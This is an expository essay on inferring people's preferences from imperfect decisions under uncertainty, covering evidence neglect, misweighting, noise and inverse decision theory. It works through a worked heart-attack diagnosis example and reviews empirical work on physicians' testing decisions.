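# Modelling suboptimal human decisions under uncertainty: evidence neglect, misweighting and noise

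## How decisions under uncertainty are modelled, and where they go wrong

People often have to act before they know the facts that matter. A doctor may start treatment before the diagnosis is certain, and a court may convict on circumstantial evidence. Decision theory, a body of work shared by statistics and economics, prescribes turning the evidence into a probability and then taking the action with the lowest expected loss. Psychologists have studied for decades how people depart from this standard. People overlook evidence, give it too much or too little weight, treat small risks as if they were large, and sometimes decide the same case differently from one occasion to the next.

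These departures from the theory are a particular problem for preference inference, the task of working out what people value from what they do. Economists, medical researchers and builders of AI systems all try to do this. When a person makes mistakes, their decisions reflect both the mistakes and their values, and the observer has to separate the two.

### The parts of a decision problem

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) define a decision problem in which a person picks one of several actions without seeing the state of the world. The person sees evidence, called the signal, that is more probable in some states than in others. A scoring rule assigns a score to each action in each state. When lower scores are better, the score is usually called a loss.

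Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, illustrate such problems with an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The following figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose that 10% of the patients who reach this doctor are having a heart attack. She knows whether the patient has chest pain and whether the ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, looks abnormal. Chest pain has probability 0.9 in a patient with a heart attack and 0.3 in any other patient. An abnormal ECG has probability 0.6 with a heart attack and 0.1 without. The two findings are independent given the patient's state, so once the doctor knows whether the patient is having a heart attack, learning about the pain does not change the probability of an abnormal ECG.

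The 10% is the base rate, or prior probability: what the doctor should believe before she looks at anything. The sum is easiest in odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not, and a prior of 10% makes odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a finding is the probability of the finding with the condition divided by its probability without. For chest pain that is 0.9/0.3 = 3, for an abnormal ECG 0.6/0.1 = 6. Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then comes down to one multiplication:

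posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Because the findings are independent given the state, their likelihood ratios multiply. A patient with chest pain and an abnormal ECG has posterior odds of 1/9 × 3 × 6 = 2, which is a posterior probability q of 2/3. The absence of a finding is also evidence. The likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.7 = 1/7 for no chest pain and 0.4/0.9 = 4/9 for a normal ECG.

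| Findings | Combined likelihood ratio | Posterior probability q | Patients per 1,000 | Of these, heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, abnormal ECG | 18 | 2/3 = 0.667 | 81 | 54 |
| Pain, normal ECG | 4/3 | 4/31 = 0.129 | 279 | 36 |
| No pain, abnormal ECG | 6/7 | 2/23 = 0.087 | 69 | 6 |
| Neither | 4/63 | 4/571 = 0.007 | 571 | 4 |

Few people would guess that patients with an abnormal ECG but no pain have a probability slightly below the base rate, since an abnormal tracing sounds alarming. The prior can matter as much as the test. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer with a likelihood ratio of about 10. He assumes a prior of 80% for an 80-year-old man, so a positive result raises the probability of cancer to about 98%. For a 25-year-old man he assumes a prior of 0.5%, and the same result leaves the probability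 under 5%.

To decide whether to treat a patient, the doctor needs losses as well as a posterior probability. There are four possible outcomes (treat or not, heart attack or not), and each could have its own loss. Laidlaw and Russell prove that only one number derived from these four losses affects the choice, as long as the right action always has a lower loss than the wrong one. This number is the loss parameter c. If a needless treatment adds a loss of A compared with rightly leaving the patient alone, and a missed heart attack adds a loss of B compared with treating it, then c = A / (A + B). On this scale a needless treatment has a loss of c and a missed heart attack has a loss of 1 − c. The doctor in the example has c = 0.2, so she regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as a needless treatment. The parameter represents her preferences, and an observer would like to find its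 value.

The expected loss of a choice is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. For the patient with pain and a normal ECG, the expected loss is 27/31 × 0.2 = 0.174 with treatment and 4/31 × 0.8 = 0.103 without it, so the doctor should not treat. In the other rows, the same calculation favours treatment only when both findings are present. This matches the general threshold rule of acting when q is at least c.

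This policy misses 46 of the 100 heart attacks among 1,000 patients, but it contains no error in the sense of decision theory, which judges a decision against the best response to the information the person had. In an everyday example from Hullman and colleagues, a person who takes an umbrella because of a reasonable forecast has not decided wrongly just because the day stays dry.

### The two inverse problems

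Inverse decision theory infers a decision maker's losses from their decisions and the evidence behind them. It grew out of screening for cervical cancer, where researchers could estimate how often the tests err but had no agreed figure for losses that combine patients' health with money. Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004), in *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio*, assumed that the standard sequence of Pap smear, colposcopy (a magnified examination of the cervix) and biopsy was optimal, and solved for the losses that would make it so. They found that skipping the biopsy would be better only if the net loss from treating a woman without disease was less than 1.4 times the added cost of a biopsy. Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006), in *Inverse decision theory*, then mapped the whole region of losses in which the standard procedure is best, and took the result as support for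 it. The same five researchers reversed their view a year later in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis* (Davies, Cox and colleagues, 2007), where they judged the standard procedure probably not optimal and preferred a confirmatory biopsy for every woman with a positive smear. Machine learning already had a related method, inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of recovering a reward function, the numerical score that an agent maximises over a sequence of actions, from the agent's optimal behaviour. They found that a large set of reward functions can fit the same behaviour, a difficulty that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace to Russell in 1998. Laidlaw and Russell later identified inverse decision theory as the special case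 of inverse reinforcement learning with two states, two actions and a state the agent cannot see.

Both methods started by assuming that the behaviour was optimal. The change of verdict on cervical screening suggests that the conclusions depend heavily on this assumption. Davies and colleagues describe two uses of their method. If the rule is optimal, the method reveals the losses behind it. If it is not, the method identifies the losses that would have made it optimal, and the analyst can then ask whether anybody could reasonably hold them. But the rule alone does not show whether it is optimal.

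### Four steps, and an error at each

To see where mistakes enter, we can divide the doctor's decision into four steps. She takes in the evidence, combines it into a belief, uses that belief to value the options, and acts.

Evidence neglect can occur at the first step. The doctor may never open the ECG, or may open it but not know how to read it, and then decide as if there had been no ECG. Laidlaw and Russell think this is a natural assumption about a hectic emergency room, where a doctor might use only blood pressure and heart rate and ignore the rest of the file.

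A doctor who has read all the evidence can still make the error of misweighting, which is letting the evidence or the base rate move her belief more or less than it should under Bayes' rule. If she gives too little weight to the fact that nine in ten of her patients are not having a heart attack, she will overestimate the danger in every row of the table. In the extreme case, she starts from even odds and concludes that a patient with pain and a normal ECG has a 57% chance of a heart attack, when the correct figure is 13%.

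A doctor may judge a risk correctly and still choose badly because of how she weighs it in her decision. She might tell a colleague that the chance of a disaster is about 13%, then choose as though it were 25%, because she gives small chances of disaster too much weight. This is called probability weighting. In a record of treatments, it can look just like misweighting of evidence, which distorts the belief itself. A researcher who collects stated probabilities as well as decisions may be able to tell the two apart.

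Noise is the remaining variation in her choices, which neither the evidence nor her preferences explain. She may be tired, tick the wrong box, or be undecided and choose differently than she did yesterday. In the usual model, such lapses become rarer as the difference in value between the options grows.

Hullman and colleagues also divide the process into four steps, each with a possible loss of performance, but they draw the boundaries differently. Their receiver loss, a failure to extract the information from the signal, is close to neglect. They treat wrong priors and wrong updating as two separate losses, and misweighting covers most of both. Their optimisation loss includes everything that goes wrong between belief and action, such as lapses of attention. This grouping is sensible for studying performance but too coarse for inferring preferences, because a consistent distortion of probabilities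 and an occasional accidental choice distort the inferred preferences quite differently.

Hullman and colleagues warn that apparent evidence for any of these errors may only show that participants misunderstood the task, since every test for a bias also tests whether people understood the problem. Experimenters also often leave out information needed to solve it. In one of their examples, participants book flights with the help of an AI model that predicts delays. They learn how accurate the model is overall and how confident it is, in a loosely defined sense, about each flight, but not how often flights are late. Even a perfectly rational participant could not compute the right answer from this information. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find flawed human judgement, Hullman and colleagues count only 10 that gave participants enough information, in at least one condition,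 for the claim to make sense. Much of the published evidence on human error in this area is therefore weaker than it looks.

Neglect, misweighting and probability weighting are systematic errors, which bias decisions in the same direction whenever the same kind of case comes up, whereas noise varies from one decision to the next. Among a hundred patients with pain and a normal ECG, a doctor who ignores ECGs treats all hundred, while a colleague who reads them but slips one time in twenty treats about five. More data help an observer distinguish the colleague's slips from the colleague's usual pattern, but with the first doctor they only make the observer more confident in the wrong pattern.

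Subtle systematic errors like these require uncertainty. Laidlaw and Russell point out that when the right answer is always obvious, a person can only err at random or every time, and neither realistically describes a doctor treating an unmistakable heart attack. When the diagnosis is uncertain, the doctor can ignore a test or give a symptom too much weight and still seem competent.

### How a mistake turns into a preference

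Preference inference is itself a decision-theoretic problem, in which the observer takes the doctor's role. The hidden state is what the person values, the evidence is what the person did, and the likelihood comes from a model of how someone with given values would behave. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe this as inverting a model of decision making. They object to the common practice of assuming optimal choice plus random noise. Under that assumption, values are the only source of systematic behaviour, so the observer mistakes any systematic error for a preference. Their example is someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that assumes the choices reflect the person's values will predict the next cigarette very well but may be wrong about what the person wants.

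Suppose the doctor ignores the ECG but makes no other error. Chest pain alone raises the odds of a heart attack from 1/9 to 1/3, a probability of 25%. This is above her threshold c of 0.2, so she treats everyone with chest pain, which is a mistake by her own values. Per 1,000 patients, she gives 270 needless treatments and misses 10 heart attacks, for a total loss of 62. If she had also used the ECG, she would have given 27 needless treatments and missed 46 heart attacks, for a total loss of 42.2.

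An observer who assumes that the doctor uses all the evidence sees that she treats patients whose posterior probability is 0.129 but not those at 0.087. The observer concludes that c lies between these two values, which implies that she considers a missed heart attack between 6.75 and 10.5 times as bad as a needless treatment. She actually considers it four times as bad. The observer cannot detect the error from her record, because a doctor who did use all the evidence and had c = 0.1 would treat exactly the same patients.

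The mistaken estimate of c would matter little for predicting whom the doctor will treat next week, but it matters if somebody wants to help her. Laidlaw and Russell give this as one reason to estimate c itself, since when people decide badly by their own standards, one may want to find them a better rule instead of copying the one they have. Decision software built on the mistaken c would read every ECG correctly but still recommend treatment for the 279 patients with pain and a normal tracing, 243 of whom are not having a heart attack, because the doctor's oversight would be built into its objective.

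So the observer needs a model of the error, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding to it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a critical essay from 2024, discusses two approaches. One is to write a long list of known biases into the model, and the other is to learn the biases from data alongside the preferences. The second runs into trouble unless something limits the errors people might be making, because a sufficiently odd error can explain almost any behaviour. The essay suggests basing the limits on what people can compute with the time and memory they have. For the doctor, a simpler remedy would be enough, namely hospital records of whether she opened the ECG file before she decided.

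## What an error-free decision maker's choices reveal

Laidlaw and Russell begin their analysis of inverse decision theory with a decision maker who makes no errors. She knows how the evidence relates to the outcomes, applies Bayes' rule correctly, and always takes the action with the lower expected loss. Even then, an observer may learn c almost exactly or hardly at all, depending on which cases she faces.

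### From four costs to one number

Suppose the doctor would put the costs of the four outcomes as follows, in whatever unit she likes:

| | No heart attack | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat | 0 | 18 |
| Treat | 2 | 10 |

A treated heart attack still has a high cost, because the patient is seriously ill either way. But the doctor cannot choose whether the patient is having a heart attack, so only the difference within each column affects her decision. A needless treatment adds 2 to the cost and a missed heart attack adds 8. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.2 and 0.8, and the first of these is the c = 0.2 of the running example.

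Laidlaw and Russell prove that only c matters by showing that, for any decision rule, the expected cost under the original four numbers equals the expected loss on the c scale times one constant, plus another constant. Both constants are the same for every rule, so the conversion cannot change which rule is best. Here the multiplier is 2 + 8 = 10. The added constant is the average cost per patient when every patient gets the right action, which is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. Treating only patients with both findings has a loss of 42.2 per 1,000 patients, and so a cost of 10 × 42.2 + 1,000 = 1,422 per 1,000 patients. For the doctor who ignores the ECG, the loss of 62 becomes a cost of 1,620.

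For the same reason, an observer cannot infer the multiplier from any record of decisions. A doctor who minded both mistakes ten times as much would treat the same patients. The parameter c describes how she trades one mistake off against the other, so an observer who wants to know how much she cares about either needs evidence other than her decisions.

The threshold rule now follows from a subtraction. If the patient has a heart attack with probability q, treatment is a mistake with probability 1 − q, so its expected loss is (1 − q)c. The expected loss without treatment is q(1 − c). The amount that treatment saves is therefore

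q(1 − c) − (1 − q)c = q − c

This is positive when q is above c and negative when q is below it. At q = c the two options are equally good, so the doctor may choose either. At any other value of q, departing from the threshold rule raises her expected loss, so an error-free doctor must follow it.

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes tests with binary decisions of exactly this form, in which base models fail to follow the rule even with both costs known. The researchers first ask the model for a probability without mentioning any actions or payoffs, so they can tell whether a bad decision comes from a belief that shifts once the stakes appear or from a misuse of the costs.

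### One bound from each level of uncertainty

If an error-free doctor treats a patient whose probability is q, the observer can conclude that c is at most q, and if she leaves the patient untreated, that c is at least q. Laidlaw and Russell obtain these bounds by writing the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that cannot see the state of its environment directly. The doctor's problem is simpler than most such processes because her action does not affect the next patient, who is drawn independently from the same population.

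In any process of this kind, the agent's belief can replace the hidden state. The doctor's belief is the single number q, so each value of q is a separate belief state, and her action in that state gives the observer one bound on c.

The running example has only four belief states. An error-free doctor treats only the patients at 0.667, so the observer learns that c lies between 0.129 and 0.667. A missed heart attack could therefore be anywhere from half as bad as a needless treatment to 6.75 times as bad. Observing more patients would not narrow this range, because they would all fall into the same four belief states.

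Observing the doctor's choices at new values of q would narrow the range of possible values for c. Suppose she also works in a second ward where 20% of patients are having a heart attack, and the two findings are as informative there as in the first. The four probabilities of a heart attack become 0.818, 0.25, 0.176 and 0.016. With c = 0.2 she now treats everyone with chest pain, whatever the ECG shows, which is correct in this ward. The observer learns that c lies between 0.176 and 0.25, so a missed heart attack is between 3 and 4.7 times as bad as a needless treatment.

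### How many decisions the observer needs

With richer evidence, such as a full set of blood tests, q could take almost any value, and the observer could estimate c as closely as desired. Laidlaw and Russell calculate how many decisions this takes. Let ε be the largest acceptable error in c and δ the acceptable probability of exceeding it. Let p_c be the density of cases near the threshold, meaning that a share of at least p_c × ε of all cases has a q within ε above c, and at least the same share has a q within ε below. Any estimate of c that fits all the observed decisions is then within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the number of decisions m satisfies

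m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

where log is the natural logarithm. Take δ = ε = 0.05. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c = 1 and 74 decisions are enough. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, with p_c = 0.1, the number rises to 738.

The proof depends on the observer seeing one case just above c and one just below. The doctor treats the patient just above and not the one just below, so any estimate that fits both decisions must lie between the two cases. With p_c = 1, each new case has at least a 1 in 20 chance of landing in the narrow band above c. The chance that 74 cases all miss that band is at most about 2.2%, and the same holds for the band below, so the total risk stays under 5%. Cutting the risk to 0.5% takes only 46 more decisions, whereas halving ε doubles the number needed.

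This goal is stricter than predicting what the doctor will do. Standard results in learning theory guarantee good predictions without any condition on p_c, because an observer who rarely sees cases near the threshold loses little accuracy by getting them wrong. In the first ward, every guess for c between 0.129 and 0.667 predicts the error-free doctor's choices perfectly.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that for every method there is some decision problem on which it fails too often if the number of decisions, m, is below log(1/(2δ)) / (8 p_c ε). They imagine two doctors, one with c slightly below a half and one slightly above, who mostly see patients whose diagnosis is certain. A record that happens to contain only such patients is the same for both doctors, so any estimate based on it must be wrong for at least one of them. This bound depends on p_c and ε in the same way as the guarantee, so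 the guarantee is as good as possible in that respect. The constants still differ widely. With δ = ε = 0.05 and p_c = 1, the proof rules out success with five decisions, while the guarantee requires 74.

### Why certainty makes c unrecoverable

If every diagnosis is certain, these two doctors agree about every patient. The only belief states are q = 0 and q = 1, which show only that c lies between 0 and 1, as the observer already knew. Laidlaw and Russell conclude that no method can then estimate c to any useful precision, however many decisions the observer sees.

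One example is a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test comes back negative, nobody would impose a quarantine, so we can't learn from the decision how an official weighs public health against freedom of movement. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, officials with different values will decide differently. The same is true of criminal trials. A juror who thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one should convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 10/11, or about 91%, while a juror who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should convict at 50%. Both convict when the evidence is irrefutable and the defendant has confessed, but only the second convicts when circumstantial evidence makes guilt 70% probable.

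Laidlaw and Russell show that decisions can contain more information about preferences when the state is hidden. Earlier researchers had expected hidden states to make preference inference harder, since the calculations are difficult and many reward functions fit the same behaviour even when the state is known. But uncertainty alone is not enough to determine preferences. Every patient in the running example has an uncertain diagnosis, and the first ward still leaves c almost undetermined because no patient there has a q close to 0.2.

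In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) find a similar limit when the person is still learning what she likes. They study a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall against the best policy shrinks to zero over time. If such a learner picks the same film genre every evening, she may enjoy only that genre or enjoy all genres equally, and no method can tell which from her choices. In general, the observer can recover her preferred action but nothing about how the other actions compare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do obtain guarantees for the whole reward function when the learner sometimes picks worse options, at a rate that depends on those options' value.

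### What the observer has to assume

Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the joint distribution of evidence and outcomes, but concede that this is rarely true in practice. A mistake about this distribution leads to a mistake about c. Suppose the observer of the first ward believes that 20% of its patients are having heart attacks, when the doctor correctly works with 10%. The observer then assigns a probability of 0.25 to the patients with pain and a normal ECG, sees that she does not treat them, and wrongly concludes that c is above 0.25, when it is 0.2.

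The same problem could spoil Laidlaw and Russell's proposed test for discrimination, which estimates c separately for, say, patients with and without insurance. If the two values differ, the doctor is weighing the same mistakes differently for the two groups. This avoids a weakness of comparing how often treated patients in each group turn out to be ill, which depends on how ill the groups are as well as on the doctor's threshold. But if two groups of equal size have base rates of 10% and 20%, and an observer uses the average of 15% for both, patients with pain and a normal ECG seem to have a 0.19 probability of illness in either group. The doctor's c is 0.2 for both groups, but she appears to discriminate because she treats these patients in one group and not in the other.

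Some methods for a related problem, the stopping problem, require less knowledge of the evidence. In a stopping problem, the decision maker can either make another observation, at a cost, or stop and commit herself, as a doctor does when she orders a further test or settles on a diagnosis. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assumes that the observer does not see the evidence or know how informative it is, but does know the true state and watches the person in several environments with different stopping costs. The method tests whether her actions are consistent with optimal stopping and, if they are, estimates those costs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains that this works because a stopping problem can be recast as a single decision by someone who chooses how much attention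 to give, so a method for one-step decisions also recovers the costs of stopping and continuing. The requirement to know the true state is hard to meet in medicine, though a hospital may learn it later from how the patient fares.

Another assumption is that people minimise expected loss. Laidlaw and Russell leave alternatives such as prospect theory, which describes how people choose between risky options, to future work. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a study of whether language models act on the beliefs they state, uses a weaker condition that also covers agents who choose partly at random and agents who guard against the worst case. The restriction to two actions is easier to remove, provided that a person's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available, because a choice among many can then be split into choices between pairs.

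Laidlaw and Russell's paper contains no experiment, so it provides no evidence that real doctors or jurors behave like its error-free decision maker, but it does extend the theory to people who err. The same formula holds if the observer knows which evidence the person ignores, but if the error is unknown, the observer needs more decisions and the theory needs stronger conditions.

### Letting the observer choose the cases

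An observer who cannot choose the cases has to wait for ones near the threshold. *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences* (Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo, 2023) describes a game in which a machine chooses cases for an expert to decide. Only the expert knows her threshold, and both players score better the closer the machine's final estimate is to it. If the machine starts with no information about where the threshold lies, the best joint strategy is for the expert to decide each case honestly and for the machine to always present a case in the middle of the range where the threshold could still lie.

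Suppose the doctor's c is 0.2. She treats the first two patients the machine presents, whose probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25, but not the next two, at 0.125 and 0.1875. After these four decisions c must lie between 0.1875 and 0.25, and the midpoint is within 0.02 of the truth. Each decision halves the range, so four always bring the error below 0.05, whereas a passive observer at p_c = 1 needs 74 to guarantee the same precision.

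The advantage disappears if suitable cases do not exist. No patient in the first ward has a probability of 0.5, so the machine could not begin. Occasional mistakes by the expert are less of an obstacle. If she is right at a known rate above one half, the machine gives more weight to the side she indicates without ruling out the other, and its error still shrinks geometrically. When her reliability varies from case to case, Robertson and colleagues have the machine present several similar cases and take the majority answer. This becomes slow near the threshold, where her answers split almost evenly.

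Robertson and colleagues tested the method on a breast cancer dataset of 569 cases, with simulated decision makers who used a random selection of the 30 available features. When the decision makers used 15 features, the method's average error after 30 decisions was 0.046, compared with 0.174 for passive observation. The passive error was 0.176 after 15 decisions, so it barely fell over the next 15, possibly because few of the cases were close calls. They treated the passive method's estimate from the full training set as the true threshold, so any bias in that estimate caused by the missing features would not have counted as an error.

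## Ignoring evidence

A doctor who never looks at the ECG can still make good use of the evidence she does use. She knows how often patients with chest pain are having a heart attack, and she can compare that figure with her threshold. Laidlaw and Russell model neglect in this way. Their decision maker chooses the rule with the lowest expected loss from a restricted hypothesis class, a limited set of rules that may not contain the best one overall. For a doctor who uses only blood pressure and heart rate, the class consists of every rule that depends only on those two measurements.

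A looser model would assume only that the doctor's expected loss is close to the lowest possible. Laidlaw and Russell show that even unlimited data would not determine c under this assumption, which makes it far less useful than knowing what she ignores.

### The best rule from a limited set

A doctor who looks only at chest pain can treat everyone, nobody, only patients with pain, or only patients without it. In the running example, the probability of a heart attack is 1/4 for patients with pain and 1/64 for those without. Her best rule is therefore to treat everyone if c is below 1/64, only patients with pain if c is between 1/64 and 1/4, and nobody if c is above 1/4.

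As c rises, the group she treats can only shrink. Laidlaw and Russell's monotonicity condition requires this. If two rules in the class are each best for some value of c, one must treat everyone the other treats. The condition holds whenever a person uses a fixed part of the evidence, and whenever the rules differ only in the cutoff they apply to a single score.

Under this condition, each patient has one value of c at which the best rule in the class switches from treating to not treating. Laidlaw and Russell call this value the induced posterior probability. It behaves like a probability because, among the patients whom the best rule treats at some value of c but not at a higher value c′, the share having heart attacks must lie between c and c′. If the share were below c, leaving these patients untreated would be better at c, and if it were above c′, treating them would be better at c′.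 For the doctor who ignores the ECG, the induced posterior is 1/4 for patients with pain and 1/64 for the rest, which is the ordinary posterior given the evidence she uses.

The condition can fail when a person's values affect what she ignores. Suppose the doctor has time to check only one finding and chooses which. At c = 0.1, checking for pain gives a lower loss than checking the ECG (36 against 45 per 1,000 patients). At c = 0.2, checking the ECG gives the lower loss (50 against 62). If her c rose from 0.1 to 0.2, she would stop treating patients with pain and a normal ECG and start treating patients with an abnormal ECG and no pain. This last group has no single switching point, so the induced posterior is undefined for them.

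Where the condition holds, the threshold rule works as before, with the induced posterior in place of q. Laidlaw and Russell's Theorem 4.7 then gives the same guarantee and the same formula for the number of decisions as for an error-free doctor, except that p_c now measures how many cases have an induced posterior near c. If induced posteriors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions are still enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% probability. But induced posteriors may well be less spread out than the true posteriors, since a doctor who uses less evidence has less information to tell her patients apart. A doctor who used no evidence would assign every patient the base rate of 10%.

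The doctor in the running example has c = 0.2 and treats everyone with chest pain. What an observer concludes from this depends on what the observer thinks she looked at:

| Observer's assumption | Inferred range of c | Missed heart attack compared with a needless treatment |
|---|---|---|
| She uses all the evidence | 0.087 to 0.129 | 6.75 to 10.5 times as bad |
| She ignores the ECG | 0.016 to 0.25 | 3 to 63 times as bad |

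Only the second range contains the true values of 0.2 and 4. The mistaken observer gets the narrower range, so a narrow range is not evidence that the model of the doctor is right.

A change in the base rate can expose the mistake. Suppose the doctor also works in a clinic where 5% of patients are having a heart attack. Given pain alone, the probability of a heart attack there is only 0.136, so she treats nobody. An observer who thinks she reads ECGs sees her turn away patients with both findings, whose probability is 0.486, although she treated patients at 0.129 in the first ward. No value of c fits both choices. An observer who knows she ignores ECGs can narrow c to between 0.136 and 0.25. If the observer doesn't know what she ignores, several explanations may fit.

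### Heart-attack tests in a real hospital

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, examined a similar decision using records of 246,265 emergency visits to a highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors had to decide whom to test for a blocked coronary artery. They could order a stress test, which monitors the heart under exertion, or a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries. They tested patients on 3% of visits. Of those tested, 14.6% later had a stent or bypass surgery, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer count as a positive result.

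To find possible mistakes, they trained a machine learning model to predict positive test results from 16,405 variables available at the start of the visit. These covered demographics, the previous two years of diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and vital signs, and the main symptom recorded on arrival. They applied the model to patients it had not been trained on and divided those who had been tested into fifths by predicted risk.

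| Predicted risk | Positive results among the tested | Cost per life-year saved | Share of all visits at this risk with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

The hospital would drop 62% of its tests if it refused to pay more than $150,000 per life-year, even though the cost across all tests, $89,714 per life-year, looks acceptable. The last column suggests that the hospital also undertests high-risk patients, because more than 60% of the visits with the highest predicted risk ended without a test.

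A disagreement between doctor and model does not show that the doctor was wrong, because the doctors had information that the model did not use. They could see how a patient looked, hear what the patient said and read the ECG. Mullainathan and Obermeyer find that this information matters a great deal. Taken at face value, the model implied 2,738 positive results among the high-risk patients without a test, when all the tests done in the same sample had produced 266. When the researchers added ECG tracings for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of these patients, and for every one of the highest-risk patients whom doctors had not tested.

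They therefore counted deaths, cardiac arrests and newly diagnosed heart attacks among the untested patients in the next 30 days. They accepted a diagnosis only if a blood test also showed damage to the heart muscle, because hospitals can earn more by recording severe conditions (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021, appendix). Of all untested patients, 1.1% had such an event, which is below the 2% at which clinical guidelines recommend considering a test. Among the 0.15% of untested patients with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% had one. If the doctors had seen something reassuring about these patients, far fewer of them should have come to harm.

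The doctors might still have recognised the danger and judged the patients too frail for invasive treatment. ECG records help to check this explanation. A doctor who suspects a heart attack will order an ECG even for a frail patient, because it is cheap, harmless and useful for choosing drugs. In the riskiest quarter, 27% of untested patients had no ECG, and 4.3% of these had an adverse event. That rate is more than twice the guideline threshold, but it is lower than the 7.5% for all untested patients in that quarter, so the doctors' private information explains part of the pattern.

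A natural experiment provides more direct evidence. Patients did not choose which triage team assessed them on arrival, and some teams' shifts led to more testing than others. Arriving during a high-testing shift made no difference to health on average, but high-risk patients did better. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that moving the riskiest fifth of patients to the shifts that tested most would cut deaths within a year by 2.5 percentage points, from 7.7%. The estimate is imprecise, because the coefficient behind it is only about twice its standard error, and it applies only to patients whose testing depends on the shift. Patients on high-testing shifts had very slightly higher predicted risk, which would make extra testing look less beneficial than it is.

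The number of patients who miss out on a test they need is also uncertain. In the 2021 version of the paper, Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimated it at 61% of the number tested. In the 2023 version, they give a range from 15.6% to 99.5%, depending on the policy they simulate. They again found both over-testing and under-testing in national insurance data covering 4.4 million visits, where 53% of tests were not worth their cost and the number of missed patients was at least 18% of the number tested. These data lack ECG results, so the findings from them are more open to the objection about private information.

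### Why preferences cannot explain the pattern

Doctors who judged risk correctly would test too many patients if their threshold for testing were unusually low and too few if it were unusually high, but no single threshold could produce both mistakes. Mullainathan and Obermeyer prove a version of this for financial incentives, showing that payment for each test can lead a doctor with accurate beliefs to test too much but never too little. The outcome data therefore let them identify an error that someone who saw only the decisions might have mistaken for a preference.

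This also affects what a hospital should do. On the shifts that tested least, doctors tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients, compared with 3.0% on the shifts that tested most, but they also tested only 5.8% of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3%. In the running example, an incentive could make the doctor's decisions worse. If the hospital penalised needless treatments until she acted as though c were 0.3, she would still ignore the ECG but would now treat nobody. By her own values, the loss per 1,000 patients would rise from 62 to 80. Teaching her to read the ECG would instead reduce the loss to 42.2.

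### What the doctors seem to leave out

Mullainathan and Obermeyer examined whether the doctors overlooked information by fitting a series of risk models, each with a different number of variables, to test results. They then checked which model best matched the doctors' decisions. The model that best predicted results used 224 variables, but the one that best predicted whom the doctors tested used only 49. The additional risk information in the larger model helped to predict results but had no detectable relation to the doctors' choices.

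In the smaller model, the variables that correlated with positive results also tended to correlate with testing. Mullainathan and Obermeyer take this as a sign that doctors mostly give the right weight to the evidence they use. If so, they resemble Laidlaw and Russell's decision maker, who does the best she can with part of the evidence. However, the match was loose, and the model describes the combined decisions of a whole staff. One doctor may ignore old laboratory results while another ignores the patient's history. To apply Theorem 4.7 to either of them, an observer would need to know what that doctor leaves out.

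Patients who complained of chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than others with the same predicted risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer attribute this partly to salience, the tendency of striking information to attract attention, and partly to stereotypes of what a heart attack looks like. They built a separate risk score from nine symptoms that are more common in patients with a blockage than in others. The 7% of patients with the highest scores were 16.2 percentage points more likely to be tested than their overall risk justified, an effect as large as moving from the 50th to the 98th percentile of true risk. Past laboratory results and vital signs had too little influence on testing decisions.

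These results could arise because doctors give symptoms too much weight or because they ignore other evidence. The doctor who never reads ECGs gives chest pain the correct weight, a likelihood ratio of 3. Yet she treats patients with pain and a normal ECG, at a probability of 0.129, and sends home patients with an abnormal ECG and no pain, at 0.087. Among patients of similar risk, her decision depends only on pain, so the same statistical test would suggest that she overweights it. An observer trying to recover c would have to correct for neglect in one case and for misweighting in the other.

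### Evidence that nobody shows

People can also neglect evidence they never see. Suppose a nurse calls the doctor only about abnormal ECGs. If the nurse doesn't call, the ECG was normal, and a doctor who treats the lack of a call as uninformative is making an error known as selection neglect.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested for this error in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding others only if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this procedure. Someone who had guessed "above" could therefore work out that every hidden number was 50, 70 or 90,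 and count each as 70, the average of those three values.

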